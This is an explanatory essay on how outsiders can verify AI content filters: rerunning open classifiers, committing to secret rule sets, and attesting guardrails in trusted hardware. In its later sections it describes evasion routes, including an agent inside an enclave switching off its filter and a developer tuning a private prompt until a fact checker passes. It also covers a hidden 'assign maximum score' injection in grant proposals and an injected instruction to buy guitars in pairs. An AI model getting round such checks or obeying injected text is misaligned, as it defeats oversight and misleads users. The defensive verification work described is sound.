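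Qwen3Guard's results depend heavily on whether it runs in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe. In one of the multilingual tests in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 91.6 in strict mode and 73.8 in loose mode. The report's averages use the better-scoring mode for each test. This makes the model look better than it would in use, because an operator has to pick a mode without knowing which will suit the next message.

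Qwen3Guard normally answers in words, but anyone who runs its weights can also read the probability it assigned to each word. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a rival system, criticizes Qwen3Guard for giving operators no numerical threshold to adjust, which is true only of its normal output.

Providers could make reruns easier by logging the classifier's raw output as well as the final decision. OwlSight separated the two and fixed the rules for turning outputs into labels before testing, so others could check the labels without rerunning the models.

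### A rerun of 1,000 messages

Even with all of these details, a rerun may not match exactly. Computers round as they calculate, so different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. One machine might give a message a score of 0.5003 and another 0.4996. A filter that blocks messages scoring 0.5 or more would then block the message on the first machine and allow it on the second.

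In this invented example, a user sends 1,000 messages to a service that claims to run a certain open classifier with a threshold of 0.5. Before comparing verdicts, the user runs the classifier on two of their own machines, one at the provider's declared precision, and finds that the two machines' scores for any message differ by at most 0.004. Nine messages score between 0.496 and 0.504, so rounding could plausibly change their verdicts. The user then compares the service's verdicts with their own.

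| What the provider really ran | Verdicts that differ | User's scores for those messages | Provider's verdicts on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared filter on different hardware | 4 | 0.496 to 0.504 | 2 blocked, 2 allowed |
| The declared filter with a threshold of 0.6 | 31 | 0.5 to 0.6 | all allowed |
| The declared filter plus a secret block on one subject | 12 | 0.01 to 0.35 | all blocked |
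| A different classifier | 58 | 0.03 to 0.98 | some blocked, some allowed |

The scores are more informative than the number of mismatches. Four mismatches with scores close to 0.5 are not a concern, but a single blocked message with a score of 0.02 needs an explanation, because rounding does not change a score that much. The user should run that message again, check that the settings match and then ask the provider about it.

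This method works less well for classifiers that write out their reasoning. A tiny numerical difference can change one word early in the reasoning, which may change everything after it, including the verdict. The user can run each message 20 times and look for messages where no run gives the provider's verdict.

A close match is also weak evidence if most of the messages are harmless, since almost any filter would allow them. A better test uses messages that the declared filter and its likely substitutes classify differently. Rare restrictions are hard to find by chance. Anthropic estimated that its hidden Fable 5 safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 ordinary messages would have about a one in four chance of including at least one affected request. Comparing verdicts would still not reveal the safeguard, because it blocked nothing.

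### When the classifier misapplies the policy

A provider can run exactly the filter it declared and still fail to enforce its policy. Llama Guard 4, for example, counts erotica as a violation. If a fiction site allows erotica for adults but runs the classifier with its standard categories, it will block stories its own rules allow. Rerunning the classifier would reproduce the site's decisions, so it would not reveal the problem.

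Classifiers that read the policy avoid this mismatch, but they still have to interpret the text. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies contained only independent rules, the middle ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed similar rules in invented terms that the model had to learn from the policy. The model had to name every broken rule and no others. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this in 38.6% of cases at the easiest level, 2.0% at the middle level and 0.2% at the hardest. GPT-5.5, a much more expensive general model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%.

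In one conversation, a chatbot advises a user on using a named person's social media posts. A rule requires the chatbot to say that this is not legal advice, and it doesn't. However, an exception waives this rule because the user has a deadline and is under pressure from an editor. The exception instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve, which it also fails to do. Models judging cases like this often applied an exception because one phrase matched, and overlooked context that ruled it out. At the easiest level, they sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it endorsed.

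The test is strict, since an average case has about six broken rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The correct answers also came from a majority vote of AI models, and human experts who reviewed a sample agreed with just over 90% of them. Still, when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% at the middle level. Much of the model's difficulty therefore comes from combining the rules. A provider could improve its filter by splitting up the policy, which would take more computation, but it would have to disclose the split for a rerun to match its results.

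A classifier's verdicts may also depend little on the policy it receives. LPG tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B gave that verdict in only 36% of cases, which suggests that its verdicts depended heavily on ideas of harm from its training. Qwen3-4B, a general model not specially trained as a filter, gave the correct verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Outsiders can run the same test on any open classifier that takes a policy as input. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar method for image filters, keeping the picture and changing the policy so that the correct verdict changes.

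The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard is useful for finding mistakes, but it is not a reliable record of how the model applied the policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content that does not reflect the policy the model received.

Some rules don't need a model to interpret them. An airline can use ordinary code to stop its chatbot from cancelling a flight that has already departed, and that code will give the same result on every computer. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that code could enforce 74% of the rules in three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, mostly with simple checks. But these benchmarks were unusually precise and covered agents with narrow jobs. Of the 80 agent benchmarks the paper reviewed, 85% stated no rules that anyone could verify, and some offered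 only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". General usage policies also contain many vague rules of this kind.

### Whether to publish a filter

Users can contest a decision more effectively if they can run the filter themselves. A nurse whose question about an overdose is blocked can run the classifier, see which category it assigned and show that it also flags text from a textbook. Researchers can look for errors that affect whole groups of people without the provider's permission. Vinay Rao of ROOST, an organisation that develops open safety tools and helped test gpt-oss-safeguard, argues that organisations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

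One argument for keeping a filter secret is that anyone with a copy can test messages against it in private until one gets through. This is a stronger form of the probing that Anthropic cited when it explained its hidden Fable 5 safeguard. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes the general case for some secrecy with the example of tax audits. If the tax authority published the signs it looks for in returns, cheats would remove those signs and the authority would lose a way of catching them.

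They also note that people are more likely to game a measure when it is weak and easy to alter. Users can easily reword their text to avoid a filter that searches for particular words, so a provider has good reason to hide the word list, but much less reason to hide the rule that the list is meant to enforce. A provider can publish the rule "no instructions for making explosives" without publishing every phrase that triggers a check.

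Publishing a filter, like publishing a system prompt, does not show that the provider uses it. Kroll and colleagues point out the same limit for published rules in general. They add that with machine learning, the code shows how a system learned but not the rule it learned. Rerunning a filter that has open weights addresses part of this problem. If a filter stays secret, the provider has to offer other evidence.

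### Committing to a secret rule set

Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for decisions made under announced rules that apply consistently to everyone. They argue that an organisation can demonstrate this without publishing the rules. Their main tools are commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Applied to a filter, their method would work as follows:

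1. The provider puts the classifier, template, policy and threshold into one file and publishes a commitment to it, called A. It does this before the decisions it wants to vouch for, in a place that establishes the date, such as a newspaper or an append-only log.
2. For each decision, the provider makes a commitment to the message, called B, and another to the verdict, called C.
3. The provider publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the file behind A, applied to the message behind B, gives the verdict behind C.
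4. If someone challenges the verdict, a court or regulator can order the provider to open the commitments and check that everything matches.

Suppose two customers suspect that a provider filters one of them more strictly. If both have valid proofs that refer to the same commitment A, the provider applied the same file to both customers' messages. It also fixed that file before it received the messages, so it cannot have changed the rules afterwards to justify a block. The customers must check that A matches the value in the public record, because the provider could otherwise give each of them a different commitment.

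Without the third step, the provider could commit to one file and filter messages with another. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. Letting an auditor open the file in private and rerun a random sample of logged decisions takes less computation, but customers then have to trust the auditor and the log.

A provider can also commit to nonsense, or destroy the key needed to open a commitment. Observers would know that it had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the provider and assume the worst about the missing file, as courts sometimes do with destroyed evidence. The zero-knowledge proof also helps, because a provider cannot prove anything about a file it does not have. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) combines similar tools with a blockchain, a public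 append-only record, so that outsiders can check secret records against secret rules and nobody can back-date an entry.

A fixed rule set may be unfair even if it applies to everyone. A secret file could contain the rule "block chemistry questions from this university", and the provider could apply it to every message. Kroll and colleagues give a tax example in which a rule singles out a person by combining postal code, gender and birth month. As one safeguard, they propose a further proof that the policy uses only certain inputs. A filter's owner could, for instance, prove that the filter does not use the customer's name or location.

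In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) objects that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code. Kroll and colleagues accept that consistent rules are not necessarily good ones. A filter might flag one dialect more often than another because of its training data, even if nobody wrote a rule about dialects. Finding this kind of bias requires looking at verdicts across many users, and a commitment does not remove the need for that work.

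### Checking a secret blocklist

Some filters compare content with a list of known items. The best-known dispute over a secret list concerned Apple's 2021 plan to find child sexual abuse images in iCloud Photos. The list consisted of perceptual hashes from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Unlike ordinary hashes, perceptual hashes change little or not at all when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture.

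According to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021), the phone and Apple's server would together compute whether a significant number of the user's photos matched the list of forbidden photos. If so, Apple could decrypt the matching photos and an employee would inspect them. If not, Apple would learn only that the user was not flagged. The phone would receive no information in either case, so users could not find out whether they had been flagged or what was on the list, even if somebody added a political cartoon to it.

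In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three public checks for systems like this one. The first lets outside groups certify that they approve the list. An operator could seek approval from groups in several countries so that no government could add items alone. Users can verify this approval without seeing the list, but they have to trust the groups' judgement.

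The second check is a proof that a particular lawful item is not on the list. Someone worried about a political cartoon could ask for a proof about that picture without learning what the list contains. These proofs cover only the items people ask about and only one list, which must be the list the live system uses. The operator could still run a second, undeclared list.

The third check ensures that users eventually find out if the system matched their content by mistake. The delay lets the operator keep a match secret at first while still allowing the user to contest it later. A provider of a hosted model could similarly tell customers after 30 days which of their requests a secret filter had wrongly changed. For a safeguard like the original one in Fable 5, customers would at least learn which answers to discard, if the provider recognised its mistakes.

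These checks work better for lists of banned images or phrases than for classifiers. A classifier has no entries to search, so a provider would have to prove that its secret model scores a given message below the threshold, which is a much longer computation to prove. Scheffler and colleagues also distinguish trust in the list from trust in the software that applies it, and say that technology alone cannot fully establish either.

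## Running a filter inside attested hardware

A user can rerun an open classifier to check whether its verdicts match the provider's, but a match doesn't show which software the provider ran. A provider can supply better evidence by running the filter in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which produces a signed measurement that identifies the code, so the user doesn't have to rely on the provider's own claim.

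A provider could run its whole service this way and publish all the code, but few companies want to publish their prompts and other private work. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer publishes a small program that contains the filter, then runs the private part of the service inside that program, where everything has to pass through the filter.

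The proposal is for AI agents that one developer runs and strangers use, such as a bot in a chat app. The developer might advertise a filter and then skip it, misconfigure it or run a weakened copy. The project's web page, Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describes a fictional investment adviser, ALICE Finance Copilot, whose developer promises fact-checked answers but has switched off the fact checker. The developer has also told the agent, in a private system prompt, to encourage people to buy ALICE stock, "even if you need to exaggerate projections". Users see a confident recommendation and cannot tell that it was not fact-checked.

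### What the signature covers

Jin and colleagues call the filter a guardrail and describe the design with a few symbols:

- g is the guardrail, whose code and settings are public.
- f is the wrapper program, also public. It contains g and handles every input, answer and tool call.
- A is the developer's private agent, including its system prompt.
- x is the user's message and r is the answer.
- m is the TEE's measurement of f.
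- d is a commitment to the exchange, calculated as d = Hash(x, r).

The service produces its proof in five steps:

1. The developer loads f into the TEE, which records m.
2. The developer gives A to f as a secret input. This happens after the measurement, so A has no effect on m and stays private.
3. The user sends x. The wrapper runs A, applies g along the way and produces r.
4. The wrapper calculates d and asks the TEE for an attestation document containing m and d, which the TEE platform signs.
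5. The user receives r and the signed document, and can check both without contacting the developer.

A valid signature shows that the document came from a genuine TEE, because the developer does not have the platform's signing key. The measurement m shows which program ran. Changing even one line of the filter g changes the program f, and therefore m. If m matches the hash of the published code, the published filter was in place.

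The commitment ties this evidence to a particular exchange. f's code, which anyone can read, calculates d from the message it received and the answer it produced. If the user hashes the same message and answer and gets d, that exchange went through f. This works only if m is correct, since a different program could put any value in d.

The developer can leave x out and sign only Hash(r), as Jin and colleagues did in a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram. This is riskier because a dishonest developer could reuse a signed answer for a different question. Suppose someone asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the agent correctly answers "Yes, that is safe." The developer could later send the same answer and signed document to someone asking about bleach and ammonia, and the hash would still match. The document's timestamp might make the second user suspicious, but including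 x would show that the answer was to a different question.

The wrapper can also add text to the system prompt. In Sahara AI's example, it adds a public instruction to give balanced information and refer users to a licensed financial adviser. The measurement covers this instruction, so users can confirm that f contained it. But the agent also receives the developer's private prompt, which might contain the opposite instruction.

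### The OpenClaw experiment

Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and send messages on its owner's behalf. GPT-5.1 supplied the agent's answers. The TEE was AWS Nitro Enclaves, so users have to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key.

The wrapper contained a small Linux system, the software OpenClaw needs and a startup script. The script restricted network access, set up the filter and started the agent. OpenClaw could reach a language model only through a server inside the enclave, and that server applied the filter to everything passing through it. The researchers turned off streaming to make filtering easier, though they say the design would also work with filters that check an answer as it arrives.

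They tried two filters. They tested Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of the Meta classifier described above, on messages from the ToxicChat dataset. The other filter was Loki, an open-source fact checker that picks out the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence. They tested it on FacTool-KBQA, a set of factual questions.

Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The measurement covers the code that made this call, and f can check the server's certificate to make sure it has reached the real OpenRouter. But users still have to trust that OpenRouter ran Llama Guard 3 with the right weights and settings. GPT-5.1 also ran outside the enclave, and its provider could apply its own restrictions, which no measurement of f would reveal.

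A developer can avoid relying on an outside classifier by using a TEE large enough to hold the classifier. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent and a 32-billion-parameter model together in attested hardware that included an Nvidia H100 chip. That model is four times the size of the Llama Guard 3 version in the experiment. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) runs the main model in a TEE together with a monitor that looks for leaked private information and rewrites answers that contain it. The system also attests the monitor's work, so users don't have to trust an outside company's verdict.

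### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected the tampering every time. Hashes and signatures reliably detect changes like these, so the result mainly shows that the researchers had connected the parts correctly. They did not simulate attacks on the hardware or attacks by the private agent.

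The enclave slowed every part of the service, which the researchers attribute to encryption and the extra network steps. The totals below are for one message that goes through the filter once.

| Step | In the TEE | Outside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Writing the answer | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Signing the attestation | 98 ms | none | |
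| **Total with Llama Guard 3** | **3,473 ms** | **2,471 ms** | **41%** |
| Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Writing the answer | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
| Signing the attestation | 98 ms | none | |
| **Total with Loki** | **22,914 ms** | **17,894 ms** | **28%** |

Verification on the user's side adds about 5 ms. With Llama Guard 3, the TEE adds about one second to the user's wait, which most people would probably accept in a chat. With Loki, a fact checker, it adds about five seconds, but Loki already takes 16 seconds without a TEE, so most of the wait comes from Loki itself.

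These percentages are rough because the time to write an answer varied widely. For the ToxicChat messages, the standard deviation was 1,663 ms in the enclave and 531 ms outside it. Every answer also depended on an external model whose speed the researchers did not control.

Jin and colleagues ran the enclave on an m5.xlarge, which cost $0.192 an hour. That is about 18.5 times the price of their comparison machine, a t3.micro at $0.0104 an hour, which is enough to run OpenClaw without a TEE. But the m5.xlarge has 16 times as much memory. They needed the larger machine because the enclave has to keep the entire Linux system, its software and its working data in memory. A developer who already rents a machine of that size would see a much smaller increase in cost.

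The difference is about $130 a month for a machine that runs all the time. That is a lot for a hobbyist's bot with ten users. On a service that handles 1,000 messages an hour, it adds about 0.02 cents per message, not counting the cost of the models.

### Errors per 100 messages

On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54, so it would miss 46 out of 100 unsafe messages. Its precision was 0.59, so 41 out of 100 messages it flagged would be harmless.

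About 23 in every 100 test messages were unsafe, judging by the paper's figures for safe and unsafe messages together. The filter caught about 12 of these and missed 11, and it wrongly flagged 8 or 9 of the 77 safe ones. In total, it misclassified about one message in five, and the developer could have supplied a valid proof for each of those messages.

Most services receive a smaller share of unsafe messages. If 1 message in 100 were unsafe and the filter made errors at the same rates, it would wrongly flag about 11 of the 99 safe messages and have a roughly even chance of catching the unsafe one.

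Loki caught more of the false answers, 81 out of 100, but it also wrongly classed 39 out of 100 correct answers as false.

### A developer who works against the filter

Because of these errors, Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They also point out that developers themselves may try to get past the filter.

The developer has a copy of the public filter, controls the private agent, and can experiment in secret for as long as it takes. By contrast, the users whom filters usually guard against have a limited number of attempts before the provider notices them. The maker of ALICE Finance Copilot could keep rewriting the private prompt until the agent's sales talk passed the fact checker. For example, the agent might describe a wild prediction as a feeling that many investors share, which gives Loki little to check. Each misleading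 answer would still come with a genuine proof that the fact checker had run.

Keeping the filter secret would make this harder, but then users could not inspect the code behind the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest instead that users should demand proofs for filters that researchers regard as best practice. They expect most people to rely on the community's judgement of a filter rather than read its code. This would rule out obviously useless filters, but it would do less to stop a patient developer, because a well-known filter is also public.

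*Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier design, gives users some evidence about quality. It runs safety tests on a model inside a TEE, and users can verify that the model they are talking to is one that passed. The developer has to repeat the tests after changing the model, whereas proof-of-guardrail lets the developer change the agent freely. If the two methods were combined, a TEE could test the filter and sign its error rates, so users would know both that the filter ran and how often it failed on the test messages. A developer who had tailored the agent to the filter could still get past it much more often than those rates suggest.

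### A private agent in the same enclave

Another weakness of proof-of-guardrail is that A enters the enclave after the measurement. If A can run commands there, it might switch off the filter or change its settings. It might also directly call the enclave's server that requests attestations and get a signature for an answer that g never examined. The TEE would still report the correct m, because it measured f when f was loaded.

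Jin and colleagues' solution is to accept prompts and other text from the developer, but not code. They also say that f must have no flaws that would let the agent run commands. In *ClawGuard*, an introduction to the software, Jin likewise says the assurance depends on "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". This condition is hard for OpenClaw to meet, because people use it largely for its ability to run tools and code.

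Other designs separate the agent from the software that checks it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system with three levels of hardware privilege. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the software that enforces the rules runs at the next, and the agents run at the lowest. An agent cannot read or change the memory of the software above it.

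When an agent in Omega requests a tool, the enforcing software checks the request against written rules and forwards or rejects it. In one example, an attacker hides a message telling the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A rule that allows only one purchase stops the agent from buying a second guitar, even if it tries to act on the message. The rules cover tool calls and messages between agents, so a developer who wanted to filter the wording of answers would have to add a classifier.

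Omega also measures the agent, the model and any adapters. Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but Omega can reuse these results. Measuring an exchange's input and output took about 0.2 seconds. The prototype did not include the separation by privilege level. Bodea and colleagues estimated that it would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes, but they have not shown that it keeps a hostile agent out.

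A developer can also put the checks in a separate gateway. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* documents an open-source gateway released as a developer preview in June 2026. The gateway can run in a TEE. It receives the agent's tool calls and allows each one, blocks it or redacts part of it. It measures its code, rules and settings before handling any calls, and signs a receipt at the end of each session.

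In "advisory" mode the gateway logs forbidden calls but lets them through, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks them. A user who checked only the hash of the rules, and not the mode, could mistake a gateway that blocked nothing for one that enforced every rule. The operator also has to make sure that the agent can reach its tools only through the gateway.

A TEE does not block those other routes by itself. Shiina and colleagues point out that software in a TEE can still send data over the network unless something in the code prevents it. Their system must record any disclosure of a user's data before the data leaves the TEE. To enforce this, they label user data in the program and use a checker to search for paths by which it could leave unrecorded. The checker covered 41,622 statements, including code from outside libraries, in under eight minutes. In a later test, all 13,402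 of the agent's tool requests matched a record.

A developer could adapt this technique to check that no answer leaves f without passing through g. The check would not cover everything, because Shiina and colleagues assume that some components are trustworthy, including the software that runs the language model. Recording added only 0.44% to the average task time, but the baseline system already ran in a TEE, so this figure excludes any slowdown from the TEE itself.

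If the developer insists on bringing private code, someone has to inspect it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a language model in a TEE could check the code for backdoors and other flaws, then attach its findings to the code's hash. Users would see the findings but not the code. For proof-of-guardrail, the wrapper would also have to include A's hash in each signed document to show that the agent in use is the one the model inspected. Users would then depend on the model to have noticed any problem.

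### Attesting a private model for grant evaluation

Proof-of-guardrail uses a public filter and does not measure the private agent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes measuring the private parts as well, for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. Applicants who knew the model and the scoring rubric could tailor their proposals to get higher scores. But if the agency keeps both secret, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether it used the approved model and rubric.

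In Bicakci's design, the agency first chooses a model, rubric, prompt template and software. It signs a list of their hashes, called the reference manifest, and enters it in a public log. The components themselves stay secret.

Each proposal then goes through these steps:

1. Software outside the TEE hashes the original file. It removes hidden material, such as white text telling the model to "assign maximum score", records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version.
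2. The TEE loads and measures the model, rubric, template and software. An independent verifier compares the measurement with the manifest.
3. Inside the TEE, the software confirms the cleaned file's hash and combines the file with the system prompt and rubric. It hashes the resulting rendered prompt and runs the model.
4. The TEE signs a bundle containing the hashes, the measurement, a timestamp and the model's evaluation.

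An applicant who appeals could ask an auditor to check the bundle. The auditor could confirm that the approved model and rubric produced the evaluation from the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. But a human panel makes the final decision, and the bundle does not show why the panel agreed or disagreed with the model.

| | Proof-of-guardrail | Grant evaluation |
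|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | The filter and wrapper | The hashes of approved components |
| What stays private | The agent | The model, rubric and prompt |
| Whether the measurement covers the private part | No | Yes |
| What the signed record covers | The message and answer | The original file, cleaned file, full prompt and evaluation |
| Published test results | Tampering, delay, cost and errors | None |

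The grant design gives stronger evidence that nobody has swapped the private components, but outsiders know less about what those components do. A rubric could unfairly favour a certain style of proposal even if every measurement matched the manifest. Bicakci acknowledges this and says the agency needs separate checks for bias and quality.

The cleaning step is also a weak point because it happens outside the TEE. The hashes of the original and cleaned files will differ whenever the software removes something, so the auditor cannot tell from them whether it removed hidden instructions or a paragraph that would have raised the score. The auditor has to clean the original file again with the same software and check whether the result has the same hash as the first cleaned file.

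An agency that keeps its own manifest of approved components has a conflict of interest, since it could approve whatever it wanted to run. Bicakci would prefer an independent body, such as a regulator, to keep the manifest.

Providers of hosted models could use a similar arrangement for filters they want to keep secret. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an automated system that looks for misuse across a business customer's related conversations. OpenAI staff see the type of activity it flags, but not the conversations. Customers can investigate the alerts, but the announcement offers them no proof of which filter examined their data. With an attested bundle, an auditor who had read the filter could confirm that OpenAI used that version on a particular conversation, without the customer having to see the filter.

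## Checking an attestation and deciding whom to trust

An attestation is only useful if somebody checks it. Without that check, a school that buys a chatbot with a violence filter in a TEE, as in proof-of-guardrail, might accept a genuine signature on last month's program or on one with no filter. The evidence is mostly hashes and certificates, so the school's software would normally check it, and should complete the first five checks below before sending any messages.

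| Check | Sign of failure | Possible attack | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Send a fresh random number | The evidence contains an old number or none | Somebody replayed an old attestation | The service reused a saved copy |
| 2. Follow the signatures up to the chip maker | A signature or certificate does not verify | Ordinary software is posing as a TEE | The school's software lacks a certificate |
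| 3. Check the firmware and its settings | The version is too old, the maker has revoked a certificate, or debug mode is on | The operator chose a machine with a known flaw | The operator missed an update or left a test setting on |
| 4. Compare the measurement with a build from source | The hashes differ | The operator changed the filter | The provider has not published its latest update, or the school used different build tools |
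| 5. Confirm that the connection ends inside the TEE | The evidence does not cover the connection's key | Somebody is intercepting the messages | A server in front of the TEE decrypts them |
| 6. Hash the answer | The hash differs from the signed one | Somebody altered the answer | The school's app changed the spacing before hashing |

### Fresh evidence from a patched machine

The random number, or nonce, prevents a provider from replaying an attestation it recorded before it changed the filter. The TEE has to include the nonce in the evidence it signs, and an old attestation can't contain a number the school has only just chosen. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft format for signed records of AI answers, requires the nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness. Tsyrulnikov also warns that a nonce the service picks gives no protection against replay.

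To check the signatures, the software follows a chain of certificates from the key that signed the evidence to the chip maker's public key, which it already has. *Verifying Your Deployment*, a guide from the AI company Cohere for customers whose models it runs in TEEs, says "Do not send data" if the chain is broken.

A genuine chip may still run firmware with known flaws. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reported a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on unpatched AMD servers. On such a server, the host may have forged even a measurement that matches the expected value, so the software checking the report should reject vulnerable firmware before it considers the measurement.

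AMD issued patches for three generations of processor. After an earlier flaw, AMD made the fix visible in the attestation report, so customers could confirm it without asking the cloud company. Not every old firmware version is dangerous. On Intel machines, Cohere treats firmware behind the latest patch as a warning, and advises customers with sensitive work to read Intel's list of known flaws.

### The source code behind a measurement

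A matching measurement shows only that the provider is running the program it said it would run. Somebody still has to read the source code to find out what the program blocks, which might include criticism of the provider as well as violence.

They also have to connect the source code to the measurement. Two people who compile the same code can get different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date. The files' hashes will then differ, and the school cannot tell from the hashes whether the cause is a harmless date or a changed filter. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets the published measurement.

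Most users will never review a service's code. In the 2023 article *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft argue that even a user with plenty of time and skill could not do so reliably. Reviewers can overlook serious flaws for years. Cloud services also commonly change every week, and an urgent security fix cannot wait until every customer has read it.

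They propose a public append-only log of code, which they call a Code Transparency Service. An update would go through these steps:

1. The provider reviews the new version and signs a statement containing its hash.
2. The log checks the statement against its rules, records it and returns a signed receipt.
3. The cloud company loads the new version into a TEE.
4. The user's software connects and receives the attestation, the provider's statement and the receipt. It checks that all of them refer to the same hash.

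The receipt proves that the statement is in the log, and the user's software can verify it without contacting the log. The receipt doesn't show that the code is good, but it forces the provider to leave a public record of every version it wants users to accept.

Requiring a log receipt is most useful against a provider that treats one customer differently. In the article's example, a provider sends one user's requests to a TEE running a special version of the service that secretly copies the conversation to someone else. The provider has signed that version, the TEE attests it correctly, and the answers look normal. But if the user's software requires a receipt, the provider has to log the special version first, and an auditor may notice it. One competent auditor can therefore protect thousands of customers who never look at the code. A provider that gave one school a stricter filter than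 everyone else would run the same risk of being caught.

The log can also help users detect outdated versions. A cloud company might run last year's program, which has a genuine measurement but a known flaw. A receipt can show that the provider registered a version three months ago and that this version was still the latest yesterday.

Auditors need the code as well as its hash, so the log's rules can require the provider to deposit the code somewhere outside its control. If a build isn't reproducible, the provider can compile it inside another TEE, which signs a statement linking the source to the result. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues built a prototype that could register 1,550 statements a second, so capacity should not be a problem. The larger difficulty is that the log deters misconduct only if somebody audits it, and even then the auditor may find a bad version only after it has done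 harm. Certificate transparency, a similar system for website certificates, is an encouraging precedent. It had logged more than 10 billion certificates by 2023, and some issuers that broke the rules had lost their trusted status.

Huang, Kao and colleagues warn in *EXIA* (2026) that the measurement will not change if an attacker later exploits a memory bug to take over the program. Their system keeps a running hash of everything that enters the program. Users run the same calculation on what they sent, and a mismatch shows that something else got in. This could in principle reveal text that the host had added to a question, but only if the user knows all the legitimate inputs, which they would not with a chatbot that searches the web.

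### Where the encrypted connection ends

Web traffic normally uses TLS encryption, which can confirm that the school has reached the provider's domain. But the provider may decrypt the messages on an ordinary server and never pass them to the TEE, so they could bypass the filter even if it is running correctly inside the TEE.

To prevent this, the TEE creates a key pair, keeps the secret key in its protected memory and includes the public key in the evidence. The school's software then checks that its connection depends on that public key.

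In 2026 researchers showed that several products did a poor job of tying attestation evidence to the user's connection. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied designs that produce the evidence during TLS connection setup. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection and that none prevented relaying. In a relay attack, the user receives genuine evidence from a real TEE but is connected to a different machine. The nonce, signatures, firmware and measurement can all still pass their checks.

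These designs fail because the key that will protect the messages does not yet exist when the TEE sends its evidence. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) found that attackers could also divert connections under Intel's RA-TLS, which produces the evidence before connection setup begins. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* says the relay problem affected Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Cocos AI's own product. According to a timeline in the IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft standard's authors withdrew it in July, and Edgeless published a high-severity warning six days later.

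Sardar recommends attesting after the setup, when the final key exists. Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells TEE software, would instead give a shared secret only to TEEs that have passed attestation and build the connection from that secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a tool that attests the server's key for the current session and holds back outgoing messages until the check succeeds. Existing applications can use it without changes.

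Cohere encrypts each request separately with the public key from the evidence, as its *Remote Attestation* explains. Anyone who relayed the evidence would also relay the TEE's key, and could not read what the customer encrypted with it.

### Matching the answer

Like AEX, Tsyrulnikov's format gives each answer a signed record containing hashes of the request and response. The school compares these with hashes of its own copies. The record, called a receipt, also contains a hash that identifies the model and a hash of the platform's attestation.

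Besides verifying the signature on the receipt, the school has to check the attestation and confirm that it covers the key that signed the receipt, because anyone can create a key and sign a receipt with it.

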